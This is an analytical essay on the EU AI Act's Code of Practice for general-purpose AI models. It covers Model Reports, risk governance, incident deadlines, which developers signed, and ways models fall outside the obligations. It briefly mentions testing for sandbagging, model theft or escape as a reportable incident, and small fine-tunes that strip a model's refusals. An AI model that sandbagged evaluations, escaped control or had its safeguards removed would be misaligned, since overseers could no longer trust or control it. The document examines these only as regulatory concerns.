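By the day of release, 1 September in the example, the AI Office must have access to a Model Report, which explains why the developer considers this particular model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that would stop being true. The report contains:

- all test results that help in understanding the risks, and how the developer obtained them;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
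- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports by external evaluators, or the reason why there were none;
- the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

A developer can write a favourable summary, but because the samples are random, it can't choose which five transcripts the AI Office reads. The Office may also ask for more. The developer may redact passages only where national security law requires it to.

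If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, around 22 September. It must then send the Office a shorter interim version without delay, giving the reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. People could then be using the model for three weeks before any official sees the detailed test results.

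The developer must update the report when something undermines the report's reasoning. If a planned change would do this, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, so the first update would be due by 1 March. The six-month update isn't required if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer.

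### Who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 concerns the developer's own organisation, and it illustrates how much interpretation the Code needs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist. The EU's Publications Office released the document on 28 October, more than 15 months after the Code came out.

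Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities. "Oversight" means supervising how the company manages risk, and falls to a board committee. "Ownership" means managing the risks day to day, and falls to the executives who build the product, such as the head of research. "Support and monitoring" means helping and checking those executives, and falls to another executive, such as a chief risk officer. "Assurance", in the narrower sense of this measure, means telling the board whether the whole arrangement works, and falls to internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

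The Commission's report notes that these arrangements reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. They resemble the "three lines of defence" model, which banks use widely and which Schuett (2022) applied to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Managers who run the business form the first line, risk specialists the second and internal audit the third. Schuett also describes a "cascading responsibility structure" among managers, a phrase that appears in Measure 8.1. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the same three lines and assigns them to a head of research, a chief risk officer and a chief audit executive. One advantage of borrowing a rule from older industries is that auditors and lawyers already know roughly what good practice looks like.

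The Commission's report uses the standard methods of EU legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

A hypothetical company whose head of research is also its chief risk officer shows why one method is not enough. Measure 8.1 lists arrangements under which the authorities will *presume* that a company has met the requirement, and one of them is that the person who monitors risk must not also run research. The company therefore loses the presumption, but it can still argue that it has "clearly defined" who is responsible, which is all that the measure's opening sentence requires.

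The surrounding text weakens that argument, since Measure 8.3 lists sufficient independence for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. The purpose of the rule weakens it further, because people checking their own work provide little assurance. A large company would probably lose this argument. A start-up with 20 employees would have a better case, since the sentence on small companies requires only that someone in executive management support and monitor the risk work, and it does not repeat the ban on combining the roles.

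The Commission's report gives signatories a common reading of one of the chapter's ten commitments. Much of the chapter relies on words like "appropriate" and "adequate", and each could need a common reading too.

### Incidents and records

If the model is directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm.

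| What the incident led to | Days until the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

The deadlines for reporting an incident run from when the developer learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. If the developer learns on 10 October that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, it must report by 15 October. If the case remains unresolved, it must send an update by 12 November and at least every four weeks after that. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

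These reporting rules are among the most exact in the chapter, although they allow delay in "exceptional circumstances". A developer that monitors its model carelessly will learn of incidents later, and so report them later. The Code tries to limit this by requiring developers to review sources such as police reports, the press and social media. In the 2024 survey, incident reporting and the sharing of security information ranked as the most effective measure across several kinds of risk, with 70 to 91 percent of the experts in agreement.

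The developer keeps its incident records for at least five years and its technical documentation for at least ten years after release. The public, including independent researchers, customers and competitors, is entitled to see much less than the AI Office. The developer must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercial secrets. For models that are similarly safe or safer, it need not publish summaries.

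### Transparency and copyright

The other two chapters also cover signatories outside the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission supplies a Model Documentation Form with the Transparency chapter, in which a developer can record what the authorities and the companies that build on its model need to know. The developer must keep this information current and protect its integrity. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the additional documentation for systemic-risk models to the safety chapter. The Transparency chapter is the most standardised part of the Code because every developer can fill in the same form, but the form mostly describes a model and doesn't show that it is safe.

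The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains that the Copyright chapter helps a developer meet its duty to have a copyright policy. When the developer's software collects text and images from the web, it must not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and it must respect machine-readable notices from owners refusing use of their work. The developer must also take steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and name a contact for complaints. These measures should be proportionate to the developer's size. Publishing a summary of the training content is a separate duty under the Act, with its own template. Some developers objected to this chapter, but it adds no evidence about dangerous capabilities.

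### A common level or a common procedure?

Two hypothetical signatories, A and B, have equally capable models. Each runs the same uplift study and finds that its model doubles the share of novices who complete a hazardous laboratory task, from 5 to 10 percent. A's Framework requires extra safeguards once a model raises the success rate to 1.5 times the baseline. B's Framework sets the threshold at 3 times the baseline, which B lowers to 2.5 times as a safety margin. A must therefore add the safeguards before release, while B can release its model as it is. These numbers are illustrative.

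Both developers have followed the procedure. Both tiers are measurable, and B has one that its model hasn't reached. B must justify its choice, and the AI Office might find the justification weak, but the Code sets no numerical limit that B has exceeded. Each developer's evidence shows that it has kept risk acceptable by its own definition, and the developer with the looser definition has lower costs.

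The main defence of this arrangement is that nobody yet knows what fixed safety standard to set. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge". The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for the four compulsory risks as still in development. Martino Lena criticises the discretion that developers have, but thinks it "overly optimistic" to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. When the Code came out, its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A fixed standard written for those models would be badly out of date by now.

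The drafters used the "state of the art" in place of a pass mark. The glossary places this beyond "best practice", which means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time. If one developer invents a better test for sandbagging, the others should in principle have to match it, without anybody amending the Code. This could raise the standard over time, but it also gives the companies a large part in setting it, and the drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. The drafters called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but they also wanted regular reviews, for instance every two years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations worldwide.

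*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 technical report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes the most detailed case against so much discretion. GovAI finds biological evaluations difficult to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Testing has also focused on the ordinary public version of a model and covered "trusted access" programmes less consistently, although these can materially change how dangerous the model is. Among other things, GovAI wants developers to specify a response for each capability threshold and report uplift in a standard format. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) similarly criticises the Act itself for specifying risks to assess but not the evaluations that would give meaningful evidence about them. It presents a public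 dashboard that runs existing benchmarks under the Code's four risk categories and grades models or providers.

The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to fix the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, but a much weaker reason to let every developer report in its own way. If A and B had to state their baseline, the size of the uplift and the response it triggers in the same format, the AI Office could see that A adds safeguards at a success rate of 7.5 percent and B only at 12.5 percent, even if nobody could prove which was right. Martino Lena similarly proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make judgement calls. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, exists to make the application of the Code more coherent and could work on such formats without waiting for a revision. The Code currently gives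 developers a common procedure, but sets common levels in only a few places, such as incident deadlines and the strength of the attackers they must keep out.

Under the Code, only the developer approves a model. The external evaluator has no veto, and the AI Office may receive the full Model Report after the model is on sale. Certification, as used for new medicines and types of aircraft, would require an outside body to check the model against a fixed standard and approve it before sale. The AI Act comes closer to this for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), these must pass a conformity assessment before they enter the market, though the paper also cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves. To decide whether a frontier model passes, a certifier would need a measurable definition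 of "acceptable risk", which the paper says no major framework for regulating AI has provided.

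## Who signed, who refused, and what does refusal change?

The Code's procedures apply only to developers that have signed it. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The table shows the signing status of 16 well-known developers at that time.

| Country | All three chapters | Safety chapter only | Not on the list |
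|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI | Meta, Nvidia |
| France | Mistral | | |
| China | | | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent |

The other 15 full signatories include IBM, the Canadian developer Cohere and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha.

### How much of the industry has signed?

Most of the 21 signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk tier, so the total is a poor guide to safety evidence. The share of providers in that tier that have signed would be more useful, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* gives it only as "most of the relevant providers", with no number or names. The Code's drafters had assumed there would be 5 to 15 providers in the tier.

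The 16 developers in the table can serve as a rough substitute. Seven of them, or 44 percent, have accepted the safety chapter. Without the Chinese companies, the figure is seven of nine, or 78 percent. Some of the 16 may have no systemic-risk model on the EU market. Article 55 would not apply to them, and the Commission would have good reason to leave them out of its count, so it can be right that most of the providers it supervises have signed. But an assurance floor should be measured against all 16, because a developer that stays out of Europe still competes with the signatories everywhere else.

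The list has also shrunk. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. A later, undated version of the European Commission's list has 28, not counting xAI. By 1 August 2026 the list had 21 signatories, the same names as in September. Compared with the version with 28, it had lost Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing, and gained AI Studio Delta.

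The list includes no reasons for the departures. According to the European Commission's FAQ, only companies that provide a general-purpose model, or may do so in future, can sign. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission publishes the names only of signatories that agree to be named. Some of the eight may have turned out not to be providers, since none is a well-known model developer, but this is a guess. Their departure does not affect the coverage of advanced models, because every leading developer that signed in 2025 was still on the list a year later.

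### The reasons they gave

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it came out. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his objections to "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that he also warned the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies.

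xAI announced its partial signature two weeks later. Its statement, in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), began with "xAI supports AI safety". It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach.

Google signed the whole Code but shared some of these worries. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, said the final Code "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than earlier versions. As Kroet reports, he remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Mistral and other European companies had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. Mistral signed the Code after the Commission declined.

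Microsoft and OpenAI gave more practical reasons. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign and welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" (interview reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). The Decoder reports that OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and to grow in the region. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission could start issuing fines, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic had not stated a position when Meta refused, but it later signed all three chapters.

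Google and Meta made similar complaints about European regulation, but Google signed the Code and Meta refused. Much of what Google disliked was in the Act, which applied to it whether or not it signed. By refusing, Google would at most have avoided the Code's extra commitments, and it would have lost the easier way of proving compliance.

xAI's choice fits badly with the idea that developers mainly want to escape safety work. It accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two shorter ones. It may simply care more about safety than about copyright. But the safety chapter also lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas a promise about copyright could limit the data it trains on. For a company that trains on enormous quantities of public text and video, that promise may well be the more expensive one.

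### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Two weeks after Meta refused to sign, the Commission issued its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. This means that a developer that follows the Code does enough to satisfy the Act. The opinion doesn't quite answer Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond what the Act requires, because a code that goes further than the Act can still satisfy it.

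The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the Code, and his claim needs testing against particular ones. The requirement for outside testing supports it. The Code normally requires an outsider to evaluate the model, but Article 55 does not explicitly require this. A company that tested its model thoroughly using only its own staff could plausibly argue that it had complied with Article 55, though it would have broken a commitment in the Code.

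The link to the Act is more mixed for the measures on company organisation. Commitment 8 of the Code covers boards, chief risk officers and corporate culture, none of which Article 55 mentions. A signatory must divide up responsibility for risk, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The first two requirements are easy to connect to the Act, since a company can hardly assess a model's risks if nobody has the job or the computing power to run the tests. The link is weaker for culture. The European Commission also needed a separate legal analysis to explain Commitment 8, which gives some support to Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty.

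On copyright, the Code over-reaches less than xAI's statement suggests. Article 53 already requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect opt-outs, the notices by which rightsholders refuse to let their work be used for training. One of the Code's five copyright measures covers respecting those notices when crawling the web, and it mostly spells out a duty that xAI and Meta have anyway. The Code's requirement to name a contact for complaints goes further than the wording of Article 53.

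"Far beyond the scope" therefore seems too strong. Most of the additions concern how a developer should carry out a task that the Act already gives it. Some are substantial, though, and outside testing is probably the most expensive. The obvious reply to Kaplan is that a company can avoid these commitments by not signing, but that is true only if the Commission doesn't hold the company to the Code anyway.

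### What refusal changes in law

A company that declines the Code still has all its duties under Articles 53 and 55, and it has to satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's FAQ, the company reports the measures it has taken to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they meet the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing them with the Code's measures. The Commission requires providers to submit these reports through EU SEND, a secure platform that keeps them confidential.

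For signatories, the AI Office concentrates on whether they are keeping their commitments under the Code. Non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the Office can evaluate them. The Commission says this is because it will understand less about how these companies comply. The requests can continue for as long as the model exists, and will typically cover modifications to it.

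Finally, under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission may count commitments carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A non-signatory has no such commitments, but the guidelines do not describe refusal to sign as a reason to increase a fine.

The value of this credit depends on the chance of a fine. Suppose that a large developer faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, that the credit would reduce the fine by a quarter, and that the chance of the fine is 5 percent whether or not the developer signs. Its expected fine is €45 million if it signs and €60 million if it refuses, so the credit is worth €15 million. If its own safety programme costs €20 million less than the Code's, it saves money by refusing. But if refusal also led the AI Office to examine the developer more closely, raising the chance of a fine to 7 percent, the expected fine would be €84 million,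 €39 million more than for a signatory, and refusing would no longer save money. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that closer examination by the AI Office would matter more to a developer than the credit.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the gap analysis is only an example of how a company might explain itself, but providers may still find it hard to avoid being measured against the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes from the first formal requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler is right, this supports part of Kaplan's complaint, because the Act requires compliance with its own articles, not with the chapters of a voluntary document. But the Office needs some standard for judging what is adequate, and the Code is the only detailed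 one it has.

Developers can also reverse their decisions. The Code has no deadline for signing, so Meta could still join, and Google could leave. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each updated version, which limits how demanding the Code can become. If a future version required much more than the Act does, signatories could decline it and switch to alternative means of compliance. The Office has a reason to keep the Code acceptable to developers, because it would get much less information in a common form if few of them signed.

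### Meta's position

Meta has to use alternative means of compliance for everything the three chapters cover. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the provider. Unlike a developer with no European presence, Meta therefore has a company inside the EU that the Commission can send its demands to.

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, so the Act's partial exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to it. The model is very likely in the systemic-risk tier as well. The summary lists more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of data, such as parts of words) each for text, for images and video combined, and for audio. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 30 trillion tokens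 would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations with about 56 billion parameters in use, which is not especially large for a leading model.

Assuming that Muse Spark is in that tier, Meta has all the duties in Article 55, but much of the detail that signatories accept does not apply to it. The Act requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay", while the Code sets exact deadlines. The Code is also the source of the Safety and Security Framework, the Model Report and the minimum standard of security. The AI Office could still ask Meta for equivalent evidence, but it would have to persuade Meta that the Act requires that evidence.

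Meta refused to sign the Code, but it doesn't reject all outside checks. In September 2026 it signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, together with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The pledge is voluntary and gives the AI Office no documents. However, Meta could submit the results of such an audit to the Office as part of its alternative means of compliance, and a good audit might satisfy much of what the Code requires on external evaluation.

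### xAI's position

xAI has a split status. For the duties in Article 55 it has the same standing as Google or OpenAI. For those in Article 53 it has to use alternative means, as Meta does, since a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for whatever that chapter covers.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, names an authorised representative in Tallinn, as the Act requires of a provider from outside the EU. It was xAI's first such summary, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, and it came eleven months after the duty to publish one had begun. An update for Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, the day that model reached the EU market. The provider's name in the updated document, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is SpacexAI LLC, at the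 same address in Palo Alto.

The Commission's template for these summaries includes questions about whether the provider has signed the Code's commitments on copyright opt-outs and what it has done to respect opt-outs. Both companies answer no to the first question. On the second, Meta links to a page about its web crawlers. xAI writes that it respects opt-out signals, but its only example is that it doesn't train on posts from X users who have opted out, which is a setting on a social network owned by the same group. A newspaper or photographer who wants to keep work on their own website out of Grok's training data learns almost nothing from this example.

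A company that hasn't signed the copyright chapter should give more detail here than a signatory, because a signatory can refer readers to the Code's five measures. Meta and xAI may have given the AI Office fuller copyright policies in private, and the Act does not require them to publish their technical documentation. Still, their public answers are weak evidence that they have an alternative that works as well as the Code.

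### Do non-signatories do worse?

Publishing a training summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check, because every provider must publish one using the same template. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 80 summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency* and has graded most of them from A+ to F, separately for transparency and usefulness.

| Model | Developer | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
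|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | Yes | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| Hy3 | Tencent | No | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Yes | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | No | D+ | D+ |
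| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | D | F |

Signing the Code does not seem to predict the grade. Meta and Anthropic have identical marks, and Microsoft, a full signatory, has the lowest in the table. The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one. All 46 come from signatories, and they include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Sora 2. This is weak evidence that signatories comply less often than others, because the Lab calls the analysis preliminary and signatories offer many models.

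Four Chinese developers, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, have published summaries, although none has signed the Code. They evidently accept that at least one of the Act's duties applies to them. The Lab lists no summary from Alibaba, Baidu or Moonshot, which are also Chinese.

The duty to publish a summary comes from the Act and has its own template. The Code adds nothing to it, so there was little reason to expect signatories and non-signatories to differ. The Act provides no comparable template for the duties in Article 55. Signatories follow the Code's format for their Model Reports, while each non-signatory designs its own. The similarity on summaries therefore doesn't show that non-signatories match signatories on safety.

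### Can the two routes give equal assurance?

The Act prescribes tasks, and a developer could in principle find a better way to carry them out than the one the Code's drafters thought of in 2025.

A hypothetical developer refuses to sign the Code and doesn't hire an external evaluator. Instead, it has a separate internal team test its model and gives the AI Office every transcript of those tests, whereas a signatory must provide only five random samples from each. In its gap analysis, it lists external evaluation as missing and argues that the full transcripts make up for it. The AI Office would see far more of the testing than it usually does. But an outside evaluator also runs tests that the developer never thought of, and the developer's own transcripts can't show what those tests would have found. Whether the substitute is adequate depends on whether the full transcripts or the outside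 tests matter more for the model in question, and experts could reasonably disagree.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, makes that judgement. It also supervises the signatories, so one authority can in theory hold both groups to the same standard. This is difficult because both groups mostly describe their own work. In November 2026 The Future Society and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about evaluation results. For a non-signatory like Meta, the AI Office has to check the claims and also decide whether the method behind them was good enough. This takes more expertise than comparing a Model Report with the Code's list of contents.

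Extra questions could make up some of the difference, because a non-signatory that answers many detailed requests may give the AI Office more evidence than a signatory that the Office largely trusts. This depends on whether the Office uses its power to ask. In August 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she would not name the recipients.

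According to its guidelines, the Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision, which would give the code "general validity" across the EU. Approval would not obviously oblige Meta to follow the Code, because a method of proof can be valid everywhere without being compulsory. In September 2026 the Commission still described the Code as a voluntary tool.

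The confidentiality of the alternative route is also a problem for competitors. Google can read the Code to learn what OpenAI has promised, even though it can't see OpenAI's full Model Reports. It has no comparable way to learn what Meta has promised the AI Office. If Google suspected that Meta was doing less, it would have to trust the Office to notice. The Office could reduce that suspicion by publishing, without trade secrets, which alternatives to the Code's measures it has accepted and why.

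## Which models and developers can stay outside the obligations?

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any legal duties, so a developer that wants fewer must get its model outside the law's definitions or keep it out of Europe. Some ways of doing this cost almost nothing, and several are available to developers of very capable models.

### Open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone can download and run it. The provider of such a model is sometimes exempt from two of the four duties in Article 53: technical documentation for the authorities, and information for companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, an exempt provider from outside the EU does not need an authorised representative either. All exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their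 training content, since the weights reveal little about the training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if anyone is free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying, so publishing the weights is not enough. A licence fails this test if it allows only research, requires a further licence above a certain number of users, or charges businesses but not academics. The provider may sell optional support, verify users' identity for security reasons and forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public. It may not make the model available exclusively through its own website if that site carries paid advertisements.

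The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The main argument for the exemption, that open models are already transparent, is weak for dangerous capabilities. Even with the weights, someone has to test a model to find out whether it can help make a biological weapon. Publishing the weights can also make the risk harder to manage, because the developer can't recall the copies or stop users from training away the safeguards.

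Meta's releases in 2026 fall on both sides of these lines. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Hugging Face, 2026). Glimmer very probably qualifies. On 12 October Meta launched its most capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

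Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, describes this split between open and closed models as the one the exemption is built around. However, the licence makes it doubtful that Muse Spark Open qualifies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". If other developers have to pay or negotiate, the licence contains a restriction that disqualifies the model from the exemption. Meta would then have all four duties in Article 53 even if the model were below the systemic-risk tier.

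European rules don't seem to explain why Muse Wonder is closed either. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reason for generally not opening the company's strongest models. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang puts Muse Wonder level with ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. A model that good almost certainly belongs to the systemic-risk tier, so publishing its weights would not have reduced Meta's paperwork in Europe.

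The exemption is worth little to a large developer, because the paperwork it saves costs little compared with the revenue the company may give up by letting everyone download its model. A university that would have published its weights anyway does benefit. The exemption barely weakens an assurance floor, because it never removes a duty in Article 55.

### Staying below the compute threshold

A much better way for an ambitious developer to stay outside the obligations is to train a capable model with fewer than 10^25 operations. The table gives estimates of training compute for four open-weight models, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The figures for the first three come from the developers' technical reports. The token count for Muse Spark Open is an assumption based on the minimum in Meta's training summary for the original Muse Spark.

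| Model | Released | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 42 billion | 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 |

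DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the computation to train that Llama 3.1 did, and it did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Yet of the two, the law presumes that only Llama 3.1 carries systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes relatively little computation partly because the model uses only a small share of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Muse Spark Open works the same way, using 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters. It would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, and other kinds of training would count too, so it may well be in the systemic-risk tier, though this can't be determined from Meta's published figures.

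The rules for counting computation also give developers some leeway. The European Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. However, providers may choose how to estimate the total, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer whose model took 1.15 × 10^25 operations could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith and stay below the threshold.

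Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, leaves a wider gap, because the computation used to train the larger model doesn't count. As an illustration, suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations training a large model and never releases it. The developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. If the large model has 200 billion parameters in use and generates 5 trillion of those tokens, generating them adds about 2 × 10^24. The total of 4.7 × 10^24 is less than half the threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer in this way from a larger Muse model, though nothing suggests it did so to avoid the Act.

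A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model, exceptionally, is not among the most advanced. This argument gets easier to make for a model just over the threshold as the leading models improve, because the standard rises with them. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards, such as good filters, as a reason to leave a dangerous model out of the tier.

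### Can the Commission bring smaller models in?

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results and the number of parameters and users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

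This power is the Act's main answer to efficient training, and the Commission has had it since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. But it takes effect more slowly than a threshold. A developer that crosses 10^25 operations has the extra duties from that moment, often before training ends. A designated developer has them only once the Commission informs it of the decision, by which time the model may have been on the market for months and, if it is open-weight, may already have been widely downloaded.

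Competitors cannot easily tell how often the Commission has used this power. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission's account of its enforcement powers names no provider of such a model. A developer that suspects a rival of staying just below the threshold has to rely on the Commission to notice.

### Companies that modify another developer's model

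Many companies take an open-weight model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a company as a provider only if it changes the model significantly, which as a rule of thumb means that its own training used more than a third as much computation as the original model's. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that is more than 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

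The Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large. Training a model with 42 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/13,000 of the higher of those two limits. Yet a small amount of training can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and under the rule of thumb a company that does this has none of a provider's duties.

This has some justification. The guidelines suggest that the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee those of smaller ones. Under the Code, its testers must match the effort of a plausible attacker, including by retraining the model where relevant. This arrangement works if the original provider is in the systemic-risk tier and runs the tests. If it is below the threshold or ignores the law, nobody else has to test the modified version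 for systemic risk.

The rule of thumb can also leave a model above the threshold without a responsible provider. For example, a developer might publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another company, which knows this figure, might add 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold. But the second company isn't a provider because it added less than a third of the original amount, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. The Commission could point to its broader test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

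Keeping every fine-tuned model out of the Act spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, such as customer service, from full provider duties that would be clearly excessive for them. A rule based also on what the modification does, for example whether it removes safeguards against weapons-related use, would catch the worrying cases but would be harder to apply.

### Older models

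Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They get this extra time without paying or applying for it. It covers all three models that the Code's drafters named as the most advanced of their time, as well as Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

The delay is longer than it appears from the date because the European Commission treats whatever a developer does to its model after the large initial training run as producing a new version of the same model. A company could therefore keep improving a model from June 2025, sell the improved versions under new names and still have until August 2027 to comply, unless it carried out a new initial training run.

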